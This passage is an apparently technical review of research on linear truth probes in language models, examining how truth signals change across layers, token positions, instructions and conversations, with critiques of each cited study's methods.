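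The share of t_P falls after layer 12. Later layers may erase the match signal, but the share would also fall if t_G grew while t_P kept its length.

The choice of layer may also explain part of the difference between models in how well truth probes work on negated statements. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about six topics and counted the topics on which the probes beat chance on negated statements. The count was zero for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and six for its instruction-tuned version. They argue that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But they tested only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where the two signals are about equally strong, and a slightly later layer might have given a higher count. Repeating the test at every layer would show whether weaker models never develop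 a strong general direction or only develop it later.

In one small model, the reversal was still present halfway through the network. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B at layer 14 of 28. A direction fitted to plain statements had an AUROC of 0.98 on other plain statements and 0.08 on negated ones, while a general direction reached 0.95 on the negated ones. The cosine between the plain and negated directions was −0.42. By the formula above, t_P still had about 2.4 times the squared length of t_G, even though the general direction already worked well at this layer.

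### How similar the directions are at different layers

Poulis and colleagues also computed the cosine similarity between the probes from every pair of layers. For the first four tasks in the table, probes from early layers pointed in different directions. Similarity rose sharply in the middle layers and stayed higher after that, which the team interprets as convergence on a more stable truth direction. Convergence was weaker for arithmetic and for counting among five or six cities.

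These cosine similarities do not test whether a probe trained on one layer works on another, because two probes can both work even when the angle between them is wide, and a change in the noise alone can change the direction of a probe's weights. Some similarity between late layers is also expected, because each layer adds to the same running vector.

The weaker convergence for arithmetic may partly be a measurement problem. The team had 700 training statements for each arithmetic task to fit 4,096 weights. At layer 25, the truth direction accounted for only about 1% of the variance in one-step arithmetic, compared with 17% in single-fact sentences. With a signal this weak, even two probes trained on different statements at the same layer might have a low cosine similarity.

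Vicidomini corrects for this kind of unreliability when comparing truth directions for different types of fact across models. If two measurements have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, random error limits the correlation between them to about √(r₁ · r₂), even when they measure the same thing. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, the limit is about 0.85. Similarly, when comparing layers, the agreement between probes trained on separate halves of the data at one layer could serve as the upper limit.

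A literature search found no study that trained truth probes at each layer and tested each one at every other layer, although one may exist. Papers that plot "transfer" by layer usually mean transfer between datasets. For example, Bhandari and colleagues trained probes on TriviaQA and plotted their scores on two other datasets by layer, testing each probe only at the layer where it was trained. Poulis and colleagues did the same for transfer between tasks.

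The full matrix would be simple to compute from the activations these studies already use, but it should include both plain and negated sentences. Suppose t_G and t_P keep their directions with depth and only their lengths change. A probe trained on plain sentences at layer 7 would still work on plain sentences at layer 20, because matching and truth agree on plain sentences. A matrix computed only on plain sentences would therefore show a large block of high scores, even though the signal had changed from mostly match-based to general. Testing the same probe on negated sentences at layer 20 would reveal the change.

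### What attention and feed-forward steps do to the signal

Vicidomini's study comes closest to a cross-layer test. Vicidomini takes a truth direction from one layer and measures whether the outputs of other layers point along it. The study covers 14 models with up to about 3 billion parameters and uses 250 pairs of sentences from CounterFact, a collection of true facts with false alternatives. The sentences in each pair differ only in their answer, and both end in a full stop, where Vicidomini reads the activation.

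For each pair of true and false sentences, Vicidomini subtracts the false sentence's activation from the true one's, then finds the direction along which these differences are largest. This direction is usually less accurate than a trained probe. In Llama-3.2-1B, for instance, it reached an AUROC of 0.69 at the best layer, compared with 0.83 for logistic regression. The best layer was roughly between one third and two thirds of the way through each model.

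The full stop is the same token in both sentences, so its activations are identical before the first layer, and any difference must first come from attention. At the best layer in each of the 14 models, a direction fitted to the attention output alone separated true from false sentences better than one fitted to the feed-forward output.

In most models, each layer's feed-forward output agreed with the truth direction fitted to that layer, and the next layer's output opposed it. When Vicidomini fitted the direction to the best layer of Llama-3.2-3B, the feed-forward step at that layer pushed true sentences towards the true side, with the two classes 0.5 standard deviations apart. The step at the next layer pushed them towards the false side, with a separation of −1.3. When Vicidomini fitted the direction to other layers, the reversal moved with it.

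Much of the agreement came from circular measurement, because the direction was fitted to activations that include the feed-forward output. Vicidomini therefore fitted new directions just before the feed-forward step. With these directions, attention in Llama-3.2-3B increased the separation by 1.0 to 1.8 standard deviations at three layers, and the feed-forward step reduced it by 0.8 to 1.4. Most other models showed the same opposing effects. An exception was the larger of two mixture-of-experts models, where different tokens use different feed-forward networks.

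The feed-forward step may oppose any prominent feature of the vector, not just truth. Repeating the analysis with a direction for another strongly represented property, such as topic, would test this.

Vicidomini also switched off one component at a time in the three layers after the best one, then fitted a new direction and measured its AUROC:

| Model | Before the three layers | After them, unchanged | Feed-forward off | Attention off |
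|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.54 |

Switching off the feed-forward steps improved the score in all nine models tested. The method picks the direction in which true and false sentences differ most, and the feed-forward steps may add a larger difference that has little to do with truth. The fitted direction would then shift towards that difference. A trained probe could still find the truth signal, so the improvement does not show that the feed-forward steps destroy it.

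To separate these possibilities, Vicidomini ran a more targeted experiment that split each feed-forward output into a part along the truth direction and a part at right angles to it. Removing the part along the truth direction improved the AUROC in 17 of 18 tests across six models, by 0.014 on average, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. The feed-forward steps therefore cancel some of the signal, but too little to explain most of the decline.

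Removing the component orthogonal to the truth direction lowered the AUROC at later layers by 0.02 to 0.03 in three of the six models. This component can't immediately affect the score along the truth direction, so later layers must use it to rebuild some of the signal.

### Forcing right and wrong answers

Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, followed the difference between right and wrong answers through whole networks. The study uses 300 questions on finance, medicine and transport, each with a one-word right answer and a one-word wrong answer. One question asks whether a retired client should buy high-yield or treasury bonds. Marín ran each model on the question alone and then with each answer added, and subtracted the question-only activation from the activation with each answer.

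In six models from 1 to 13 billion parameters, the resulting vectors for right and wrong answers had nearly the same average length, within 6% at all the depths reported. But they pointed in increasingly different directions, with a cosine of 0.65 to 0.80 in the middle layers. For two vectors of length r at an angle θ, the squared distance between their ends is

distance² = 2r² · (1 − cos θ)

so a cosine of 0.7 puts them about 0.77r apart. A detector that measured only how far an answer moves the activation would therefore miss most of the difference.

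However, any two different words might move apart this way. Marín acknowledges that the study needs a third run with an unrelated word. It is also unclear which token was measured. Marín reports a cosine of 1.00 before the first layer, but if the measured token were the answer itself, the two runs would already differ there. That value would make sense if both runs ended in the same token after the answer.

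Marín also compared the probabilities of the two answers at intermediate layers by applying each model's output step there, a method called the logit lens. When given the wrong answer, three models assigned it a probability up to 11.5 times that of the right one. When given the right answer, the models favored that answer instead. In both cases the models favored the word they had just been given, so the result could be simple repetition, although the title describes it as rejection.

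Marín tried to find the layer responsible by copying activations from the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run, one layer at a time. This did not consistently restore the right answer in LLaMA-2-13B or Mistral 7B. But copying the activation just before the output should restore it almost completely, because the model makes its prediction from that activation. The lack of recovery even there suggests a fault in the procedure, so the result is not good evidence that the process is spread over many layers.

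### Changes between layers as a signal

A truth detector can also use the change from one layer to the next instead of the activation itself. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, computed

d(l, t) = h(l + 1, t) − h(l, t)

for every layer and token, and fed these changes in order to an LSTM. They trained it to recognize correct answers in one question-answering dataset and tested it on eight others. The table shows the average accuracy on the other datasets in percent, using Llama-3.1-8B:

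| Classifier | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy | Trained on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, middle layer | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
| LSTM on changes, all tokens and layers | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| LSTM on activations, all tokens and layers | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| LSTM on changes, final token only | 73.7 | 76.1 | Not reported |
| LSTM on changes, middle layer only | 70.4 | 70.8 | Not reported |
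| Changes with their order ignored | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |

The final-token row is the most relevant to depth because it keeps the position fixed. In that row, the LSTM beats the linear probe by 3 and 5 points. But the LSTM is nonlinear and takes every layer as input, so the gain could come from the more flexible classifier or from access to a better layer. Training an LSTM or another nonlinear classifier on one layer of the final token would help separate these explanations.

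The changes between layers contain almost the same information as the activations, because adding them to the starting vector recovers the activations at every layer. Any advantage of using the changes must therefore come from making useful patterns easier to learn. The results are mixed, as the changes work clearly better when training on OpenBookQA but the activations work better when training on ARC-Challenge.

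The classifier may exploit something other than correctness, since it scored higher on the yes-or-no dataset BoolQ after training on ARC-Challenge (96.9%) than after training on BoolQ itself (85.1%). Damirchi and colleagues also tried simple measures, such as the size of each change and how sharply its direction turned, but none worked consistently across datasets.

Vicidomini found much less benefit from combining layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, classifiers that used readings from all layers scored from 0.015 lower to 0.019 higher in AUROC than the best single layer. Those classifiers received only one or two numbers per layer or a separate probe score from each, so they could not use the full pattern of changes as the LSTM could. Vicidomini also tested them on the same kind of data they were trained on. The two studies are therefore compatible, but neither shows that truth is encoded in the path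 through the layers.

### Lower scores in the last layers

Several studies find that truth probes are most accurate in the middle of the network. In the six models Marín tested, accuracy peaked at 0.74 to 0.85 between 21% and 52% of the way through the network, then dropped 0.07 to 0.12 by the last layer. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found a peak in the middle layers for all its models and datasets. *DePass* (2025) instead found that accuracy generally rose with depth in Llama and Qwen models, often exceeding 90% in the middle-to-late layers.

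These studies trained a new probe at every layer, so a change in direction cannot explain the decline by itself. If a model only rotated the vector, the new probe would learn the rotated direction and separate the classes equally well.

The truth signal can also become harder to read without shrinking if the noise around it grows. Suppose the averages for true and false statements stay 2 units apart while the standard deviation of the noise rises from 1 to 2. The best possible AUROC then falls from 0.92 to 0.76. Noise could grow this way at the final token as the model adds information about what comes next. Truth could also change into a nonlinear form that linear probes can't fully detect, but Azaria and Mitchell saw a decline in late layers with nonlinear probes too.

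Some of the decline may come from how the probes were trained. Marín had 600 activations with right or wrong answers, each with up to 5,120 entries, so a probe could easily fit chance patterns. Within a single domain, Marín reports near-perfect AUROCs from the early middle layers onwards, which does not fit a large loss of information. If those scores came from questions the probes had not been trained on, the decline in the combined data may reflect differences between domains. If the scores included the training questions, they are weak evidence, because a probe can easily separate 200 activations in so many dimensions, whatever their labels.

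On balance, the evidence suggests that later layers partly cancel the truth signal and partly drown it out, rather than remove it. Marín's probes still had an accuracy of 0.62 to 0.76 at the last layer, and Vicidomini directly measured only a small amount of cancellation.

Researchers could estimate how much of the decline comes from limited training data by learning a map from the last layer's activations to a middle layer's, which requires no truth labels. If the middle layer's probe worked well on the mapped activations, the last layer would still contain the information in linear form. If the probe worked poorly, the map might have lost the information, so researchers would also need to train a new probe on many more labelled statements.

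## Truth across token positions

Probing the last token in every layer shows how a truth signal develops with depth, but not where else in the text it appears. Researchers can train a probe at any token of a response, and different tokens can hold different information. When the model writes the text, the label is whether its answer is correct, and related signals can appear before, during and after the answer. For a sentence the model reads, the label is whether the statement is true, which no position can hold until the claim is complete.

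### Answer correctness along a response

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, mapped where information about answer correctness appears across layers and token positions. Four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, gave free-form answers to questions from ten datasets. The researchers labeled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer, and left out refusals. They trained a separate logistic regression probe at every layer and position, from the last token of the question to the last token of the response.

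In a free response, the answer can appear anywhere. If a model writes that the capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city, only "Hartford" answers the question. Orgad and colleagues use the term "exact answer tokens" for the tokens whose change would alter whether the answer is correct, regardless of the text that follows. To find them in open-ended answers, they searched each response for the reference answer. When that failed, they asked Mistral-7b-Instruct to extract the phrase that answered the question, and they dropped responses in which it found none. An exact answer often has several tokens, so they probed its first and last tokens and the tokens just before and after it.

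In Mistral-7b-Instruct, the signal was strong right after the question and weakened as the response began. It peaked at the exact answer tokens and rose again, less strongly, towards the end. Nearly all the models and datasets showed this pattern, with the best probes usually in the middle to late layers. The table gives AUROCs for two of the models, with the layer chosen separately for each position:

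| Position | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, Math | Llama 3, TriviaQA | Llama 3, Winobias | Llama 3, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Second-to-last token | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

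The exact answer has the highest score in all six columns, but its lead over the last token ranges from 0.02 to 0.18. For Llama 3 on TriviaQA, probing only the last token would lower the score slightly. The order of the other positions is less consistent, and the end of the question scores higher than the last token only for Mistral on TriviaQA.

Orgad and colleagues tested each probe only at the position where they trained it, so their map corresponds to the diagonal of a transfer matrix and can't show whether the signals before and after the dip are the same.

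### Expected success before the answer

The signals before and during the answer may well differ, because at the last token of the question the model has not yet written anything that could be right or wrong. A probe at that position can still detect whether the model is likely to answer correctly, for instance because the subject of the question appeared often in its training data. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the early signal encodes the model's general ability to answer the question. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* cites *No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado and colleagues, 2025), which uses linear probes on the question alone to predict a model's accuracy.

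A probe can reach a high AUROC by detecting how likely the model is to answer a question correctly, without any information about the particular answer. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model answers 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones correctly. Easy questions then account for 75% of its correct answers and 12.5% of its wrong ones. If a probe detects only whether a question is easy, it scores the correct answer higher in 0.75 × 0.875 = 66% of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and ties in another 31%. Its AUROC is therefore 0.66 + 0.31 / 2, or about 0.81.

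Orgad and colleagues had the models pick the most probable token at every step, so the question fully determines each model's answer. A model could also, in principle, select "Hartford" before generating its first word and already represent whether that answer fits the question. Because each model gives only one answer per question, a probe can't distinguish a representation of whether this planned answer fits from a general estimate of how likely the model is to succeed.

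The same problem affects the exact answer tokens, because attention can copy information about likely success from the question to the answer. Part of the probe's 0.85 score there for Mistral on TriviaQA may come from the signal that already gives 0.76 at the end of the question. A cleaner test compares right and wrong answers to the same question. The activation at the end of the question is the same whichever answer follows, so a probe there can only score 0.5 on this test.

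Orgad and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind for a different purpose. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe trained at the last exact answer token to pick the answer most likely to be correct. This raised accuracy on all three tasks they tested. Some of the largest gains, of 30 to 40 percentage points, came on questions where the model had no preference for the correct answer. These gains look large partly because the model's default answer is usually wrong on such questions, so even a random pick would sometimes do better. But a signal about the question alone would give all 30 answers the same score, so a probe that consistently beats random picks must use information about the answer itself.

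### Uncertainty at the first wrong token

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied where in a false phrase of several tokens the error is easiest to detect. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which annotators marked the hallucinated passages. They recomputed the output probabilities of three Llama 2 models and Mistral-7b-Instruct for every token, and tested how well simple measures of uncertainty separated hallucinated tokens from the rest.

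The best measure was entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. For the first token of a hallucinated passage, entropy had an AUROC close to 0.8 in all four models. For the later tokens in the passage, every measure scored only slightly above 0.5. The median passage had six to eight tokens, so most hallucinated tokens were hard to detect this way.

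The drop makes sense because entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, and little uncertainty remains after the first wrong one. If a model wrongly starts naming Mozart as the composer of a piece, it may be uncertain about "Wolfgang" but then nearly certain about "Amadeus", even though both tokens are equally part of the false claim.

Orgad and colleagues found the reverse with probes on activations, which worked better at the last token of the exact answer than at the first. The two results are compatible because the probabilities for a token come from the activation at the position before it, so they reflect the model's uncertainty before it generates the wrong word. The activation at the end of a name can reflect the complete name and how well it fits the question. Snel and Oh suggest that activations might amplify the advantage of the first token, but the probe results from Orgad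 and colleagues suggest the opposite for short answers.

Output probabilities carry some of the truth-related information at the exact answer tokens. In Mistral on TriviaQA, the lowest log-probability of any token in the response predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.63. Using only the exact answer tokens raised this to 0.75, compared with 0.85 for the probe. Part of the probe's peak at these tokens may therefore come from uncertainty about which answer to give, but the probe also uses information that the lowest log-probability doesn't capture.

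### The newline after the answer

Orgad and colleagues found that the token right after the exact answer was about as informative as the last token of the answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) examined this position more closely in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. They had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, then showed it each question again with its own answer, followed by a newline and a request to verify the answer with Y or N. They trained their main probe on the activation at the newline, which can't depend on the request because the request comes later.

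At layer 30, the probe predicted the model's Y or N with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the best combination of other predictors, including the model's stated confidence. Among wrong answers alone, the probe scored 0.958 and the other predictors 0.715. A probe at the third token of the question, before the answer appears, added nothing to the other predictors. The basis for the model's verdict is thus present before the model is asked for one.

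But the verdict is often wrong. Gemma output Y for 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its incorrect ones. Because the verdict has only two values, a probe that detected it perfectly, and nothing else, would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.98 − 0.68) / 2 = 0.65 for correctness. The actual probe score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict and 0.46 with correctness.

Kumaran and colleagues also compared this signal with the model's knowledge of the question. They sampled 20 answers per question, used the share of correct ones to estimate how reliably the model knows the answer, and trained another probe to predict that share. The two probes' weights had a cosine of 0.007, which the team takes as evidence that the signals are geometrically independent. This fits the idea that a model's expected success on a question differs from its judgment of a particular answer. But an ordinary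 cosine near zero doesn't rule out that each probe could predict the other's label, and the two labels probably correlate, since a model should endorse its answers more often when it knows the subject. Testing each probe on the other's label would check independence more directly.

Activations at the newline also contained some information about whether the model would succeed when it revised a wrong answer. Among 856 wrong answers that the model changed, a probe predicted which changes would be correct with an AUROC of 0.61, while the other predictors were near chance. AUROCs were higher, from 0.81 to 0.86, when Gemma was given wrong answers that another model had written. So even at a single site, "the truth signal" can refer to several things, and which one a probe learns depends on the labels used to train it.

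Probes could also predict the verdict from the tokens 6, 12 and 18 positions after the newline, which are inside the request. Interventions would be needed to test whether the model uses the information at those positions.

### Verdicts on words that come before a claim

When a model reads a sentence, the words before the claim is complete can't show whether it is true. A probe applied to those words still produces scores, which can look like confident judgments.

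In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) give an example in which probes trained on the last token assign confident labels to words such as "the", "city" and "of". They tested the problem more broadly on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using true and false statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. They also included statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which they labelled as neither true nor false.

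"The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models" evaluates each probe both on the last token alone and on all tokens in the sentence. In the second test, the token with the highest score for any class determines the label. Probes trained on the last token do much worse in this test than in the first. sAwMIL, a new method that uses all tokens in training, performs about equally well in both.

A shifted threshold is enough to cause such a failure. Imagine a probe that gives true statements a score of 1 and false ones −1 at the full stop, but gives every statement a score of 3 at "city". The word "city" then has the most extreme score in every sentence, and the probe labels all of them true. Its direction may still separate true statements from false ones at the full stop and at the country name. Confident scores on early words are a problem for scanning a text for falsehoods, but they don't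 show whether the truth direction changes between positions. Comparing the probe's AUROC at the country name and at the full stop would address that question.

The comparison also favors sAwMIL, because the method learns explicitly which tokens to ignore. It trains in three steps:

1. It fits a linear classifier to whole sentences, looking for a few tokens that mark a sentence as, say, true.
2. It relabels the highest-scoring tokens as positive, but only if they belong to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia." All other tokens become negative.
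3. It trains an ordinary linear classifier on these new labels.

sAwMIL is trained with the words before the claim as negative examples, while a last-token probe is not trained on them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticize the assumption that truth is localized at the last token, and they are right that this isn't guaranteed. But in their results, an ordinary classifier with the same three labels did about as well as sAwMIL when both used only the last token. Much of sAwMIL's advantage over older probes therefore seems to come from the third label. For these short statements, the last token contained the information, but the last-token probes failed when applied elsewhere.

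### Training on individual tokens

*Try training token-level probes*, a forum post on a short research sprint, proposes a more precise probe that responds only to the words that make a statement false. In "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is London", for example, only "London" is false. The sprint used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model. One version of Claude wrote about 500 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and another version marked the false tokens. About 100 questions had usable labels.

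The post compares four ways to train a linear probe at layer 12:

| Training data | Result |
|---|---|
| Average activation over the text | Classifies answers fairly well; scores on single tokens spread out or in the wrong places |
| Last token only | Similar |
| Every token, with the label of the whole answer | Classifies poorly |
| Every token, with its own label | High scores mostly on the false words |

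The poor result in the third row is expected because right and wrong answers often begin with the same tokens. The probe then receives identical activations with opposite labels.

The contrast between the second and fourth rows is the most relevant to position. Truth appears diffuse with one probe and local with the other, but the two are trained to detect different things. A last-token probe is trained to detect whether the statement so far is false, and its training doesn't determine its scores at other positions. A token-level probe is trained to detect whether the current word is the false one, so it must give low scores to neutral words after the error, even though the statement as a whole is still false. A sharp peak at the false word therefore doesn't show that the model stores information about the error only there.

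The token-level probe also classified whole answers better than the probe on average activations, although it had only 114 labelled statements and the other had more than 600. However, the two probes were tested on different examples, and the regularization strength was chosen using the test data. The token-level probe worked only partly in a quick check on statements in a different format. As a control, the post suggests moving all the labels by one token and retraining. If the probe then learned to mark the word after the error just as well, its precision would reflect the labels more than any special signal at the false word.

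Word order also limits what a token-level probe can find. In "The human heart has two chambers", the false word is "two", but information that the claim is false can appear only at "chambers", so a probe that must mark "two" can only guess.

### From an appended verdict to the end of an answer

Few of these results show whether a probe trained at one position works unchanged at another. The exception is a test in which Bhandari and colleagues moved probes trained at an added "True" or "False" to the end of the answer. The table gives the AUROCs on TriviaQA. The first two score columns and the last are for nonlinear probes.

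| Model | At the added word | Moved to the end of the answer | Best linear probe, moved | New probe trained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 | Not significant | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | Not significant | Not significant | 0.62 |

In Gemma, the moved probe performed about three quarters as far above chance as a probe trained at the end of the answer. In Llama, only two of the three linear probes were significant, and both scored near 0.56.

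The label, which is whether the added word is the right verdict, complicates this test. Let c be +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let v be +1 for "True" and −1 for "False". The label is then

z = c · v

The team used equal numbers of all four combinations, so neither the answer nor the added word predicts z on its own. As with matching and negation, a linear probe succeeds only if the model has already combined the two signals. The best linear probes scored between 0.61 and 0.71 at the added word, so the model combines them at least partly.

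Bhandari and colleagues note as a limitation that a nonlinear probe can also do the multiplication. Such a probe would give unpredictable results at the end of the answer, where there is no added word, because its score there would be c · v₀, where v₀ is the activation's value along the direction that distinguishes "True" from "False". The probe would rank correct answers above wrong ones if v₀ is positive, score at chance if it is near zero, and reverse the ranking if it is negative. Gemma and Llama could therefore give different results even if they represent correctness in equally stable ways. The one-sided significance test would also hide a reversal, so the AUROCs for the entries marked as not significant would help show whether one occurred.

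The choice of layer may matter too. The team moved each probe to the end of the answer but kept it at the same layer. In Qwen, the nonlinear probe at the added word did best at layer 20, while the new probe at the end of the answer did best at layer 10, the lowest layer examined. Testing each moved probe at every layer would account for the delay when attention copies information between positions.

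A cleaner experiment would keep the added word fixed. It would train a probe for answer correctness at the added word, using only answers followed by "True", and test the probe at the end of the answer. Repeating this with "False" would show whether the added word changes the probe's direction.

### An instruction and an answer cue

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* always labels statements by whether they are true, but varies the surrounding text. Poulis and colleagues compared a bare statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France.", with the same statement placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:". In both cases they probed the final token, which is the full stop in the bare statement and the colon in the longer prompt.

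In Llama-3.1-8B, the two truth directions had low cosine similarity in early and middle layers, and for simple facts they were nearly at right angles. In the last layers, they were more similar for arithmetic and counting. Probes trained on the bare statements also transferred unevenly to the longer prompt. Their AUROC dropped sharply at particular layers for plain and negated facts, was consistently much lower for counting, and fell less for arithmetic.

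The team ran several controls to find out which part of the added text mattered:

| Before the statement | After the statement | Truth direction at the final token, compared with the bare statement |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | Low similarity for most tasks and layers |
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer." | Almost the same as with the colon |
| "Is the following correct?" | Nothing | High similarity |
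| "Read the following sentence." | "Answer:" | Low in most layers, but higher than with the evaluation question |
| "Green table running bright." | "Answer:" | Low in most layers, but higher than with the evaluation question |

Replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference, so the punctuation does not cause the change in direction. Removing the answer cue had a large effect. With only the evaluation question before the statement, the direction at the end of the statement was close to the original, and Poulis and colleagues conclude that the question alone is not enough to cause the change.

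The effect that the paper attributes to instructions is largely a difference between two token positions. Under causal attention, later tokens cannot affect earlier activations, so the activation at the statement's full stop is the same whether or not "Answer:" follows. The result of the control without a cue therefore also applies to the full stop in the complete prompt. Within that prompt, the truth direction at the full stop is close to that of the bare statement, while the direction at the cue differs from both.

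The similarities also limit how close the directions at the full stop and the cue can be. For example, if the bare statement's direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the full-stop direction and 0 with the cue direction, the cosine between the full-stop and cue directions can't exceed √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. Training a probe at the full stop and testing it at the cue would measure the transfer directly.

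Once the cue is present, the evaluation question has its own effect, since it moves the direction further than the nonsense sentence or the request to read does. It also changes how well probes transfer between tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to factual statements without instructions, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on them with any of the three instructions tested. The two control texts did not produce this gain. One explanation is that the request leads the model to prepare an answer, which has a similar form for sums and facts. In the two Gemma models, however, the gain appeared mainly for probes trained on counting tasks.

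A probe at the cue may detect the answer the model is about to give instead of whether the statement is true. Directions were highly similar across differently worded instructions, including one asking whether the statement was "TRUE or FALSE" and one asking whether it was correct. This makes it less likely that the probe detects one particular output word, but it could still detect an affirmative reply, since "TRUE" and "Yes" both affirm the statement. Asking "Is the following incorrect?" would separate the statement's truth from the model's reply, because the right reply to a true statement would then be "No". If the probe's output reversed under this question, the probe would be detecting the reply.

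### Three causes of failed transfer

A probe can fail at a new position because the signal is not there yet. The signal cannot be there before the claim is complete, and it may also be missing at a later position if the layer is too low. Poulis and colleagues found the largest drop for one-step sums at layer 12, where correctness is still hard to read even in the bare sums. In some tasks, instructions also meant that truth became readable only at a higher layer, with the strongest effect for counting among two cities. Comparing two positions at the same layer can therefore compare a finished computation with an unfinished one. Training a new probe at the target position reveals this problem, because the new probe fails there too and improves in higher layers.

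If a probe trained at one token position fails at another, but a new probe trained at the second position works, the direction that represents truth may have changed between them. The full stop and the answer cue are the best candidates so far for such a change, since the statement and the label are the same at both. Fitting a linear map from activations at the cue to activations at the full stop, without using truth labels, would help test whether the cue holds the same information in a different format.

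But a probe trained at a new position can also work because it learns a different quantity that correlates with the same label. Probes trained on correctness could learn expected success at the end of the question, the fit between question and answer at the exact answer tokens, and the coming verdict at an answer cue. Poor transfer between these positions would then be weak evidence of how the model encodes any one of the three. Researchers can check for this by recording all three labels for each answer and scoring each probe against all of them when they test it at another position. A probe that fails to predict correctness there may still detect a usable signal if it predicts the model's verdict.

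Successful transfer needs the same check. In the example of easy and hard questions, a probe for expected success would have an AUROC of 0.81 wherever the model copies that signal, even if no position contained information about the answer itself. The AUROC would fall to 0.5 when comparing right and wrong answers to the same question, because difficulty could no longer separate them.

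## Why a probe can score below chance in a new context

A truth probe scores near chance at a new token position if it detects no signal there. When the text before a statement changes, some probes instead score far below chance because they reliably rank false answers above true ones. Negation reversed a probe that had learned to match cities with countries. Conversations, instructions and assigned roles can also reverse a truth probe. Either the model's representation of truth has changed, or the probe was measuring something that only coincided with truth in its training data. Reversals also occur in brain recordings, where they still have no agreed explanation.

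### A factuality direction that flips during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked a truth direction from turn to turn. They collected yes-or-no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and the factual answer was "Yes" for half of them. They ran Gemma 3 27B on each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token in every layer. They trained a logistic regression on these activations to separate factual from non-factual answers.

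In a first test, Lampinen and colleagues used a short exchange to tell Gemma that it was opposite day, with two wrong answers as examples. The probe then ranked non-factual answers above factual ones on new science questions, and Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The researchers suspected that the probe had learned to identify the reply that suited the prompt, which in ordinary prompts is the factual one. They therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, still labelling answers by whether they were factually correct, and used the new probe in the main experiments.

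These experiments put a whole conversation before each question. In one conversation, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma had written neither, but the team replayed the chatbot's lines as if it had. They summarized the probe's scores φ as a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(question, factual answer) − φ(question, non-factual answer)]

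A negative margin means that non-factual answers score higher overall. Subtracting one answer's score from the other's removes any shift that affects both answers to a question equally, and a general preference for "Yes" cancels out because "Yes" is right half the time. A shifted threshold, which complicates the Greek word-order results, therefore can't make the margin negative. However, a few questions with large reversals could make it negative even if many others have no reversal.

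In both conversations, the margin for generic facts stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the topic fell below zero. The share of questions that Gemma itself answered correctly followed a similar pattern:

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
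| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | 0% |

The margin also flipped when the team held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. The team also added a final turn to the chakra conversation in which the chatbot criticizes its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions then moved much of the way back, but not above zero. The margin for generic facts also shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

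Stories had much less effect. The margin hardly changed after a user-requested story about a civilization inside the sun. A story about a language model becoming conscious lowered it somewhat, but far less than the conversation on the same subject. Reading about a topic is therefore not enough to cause the full flip, although the story and the conversation also differed in wording.

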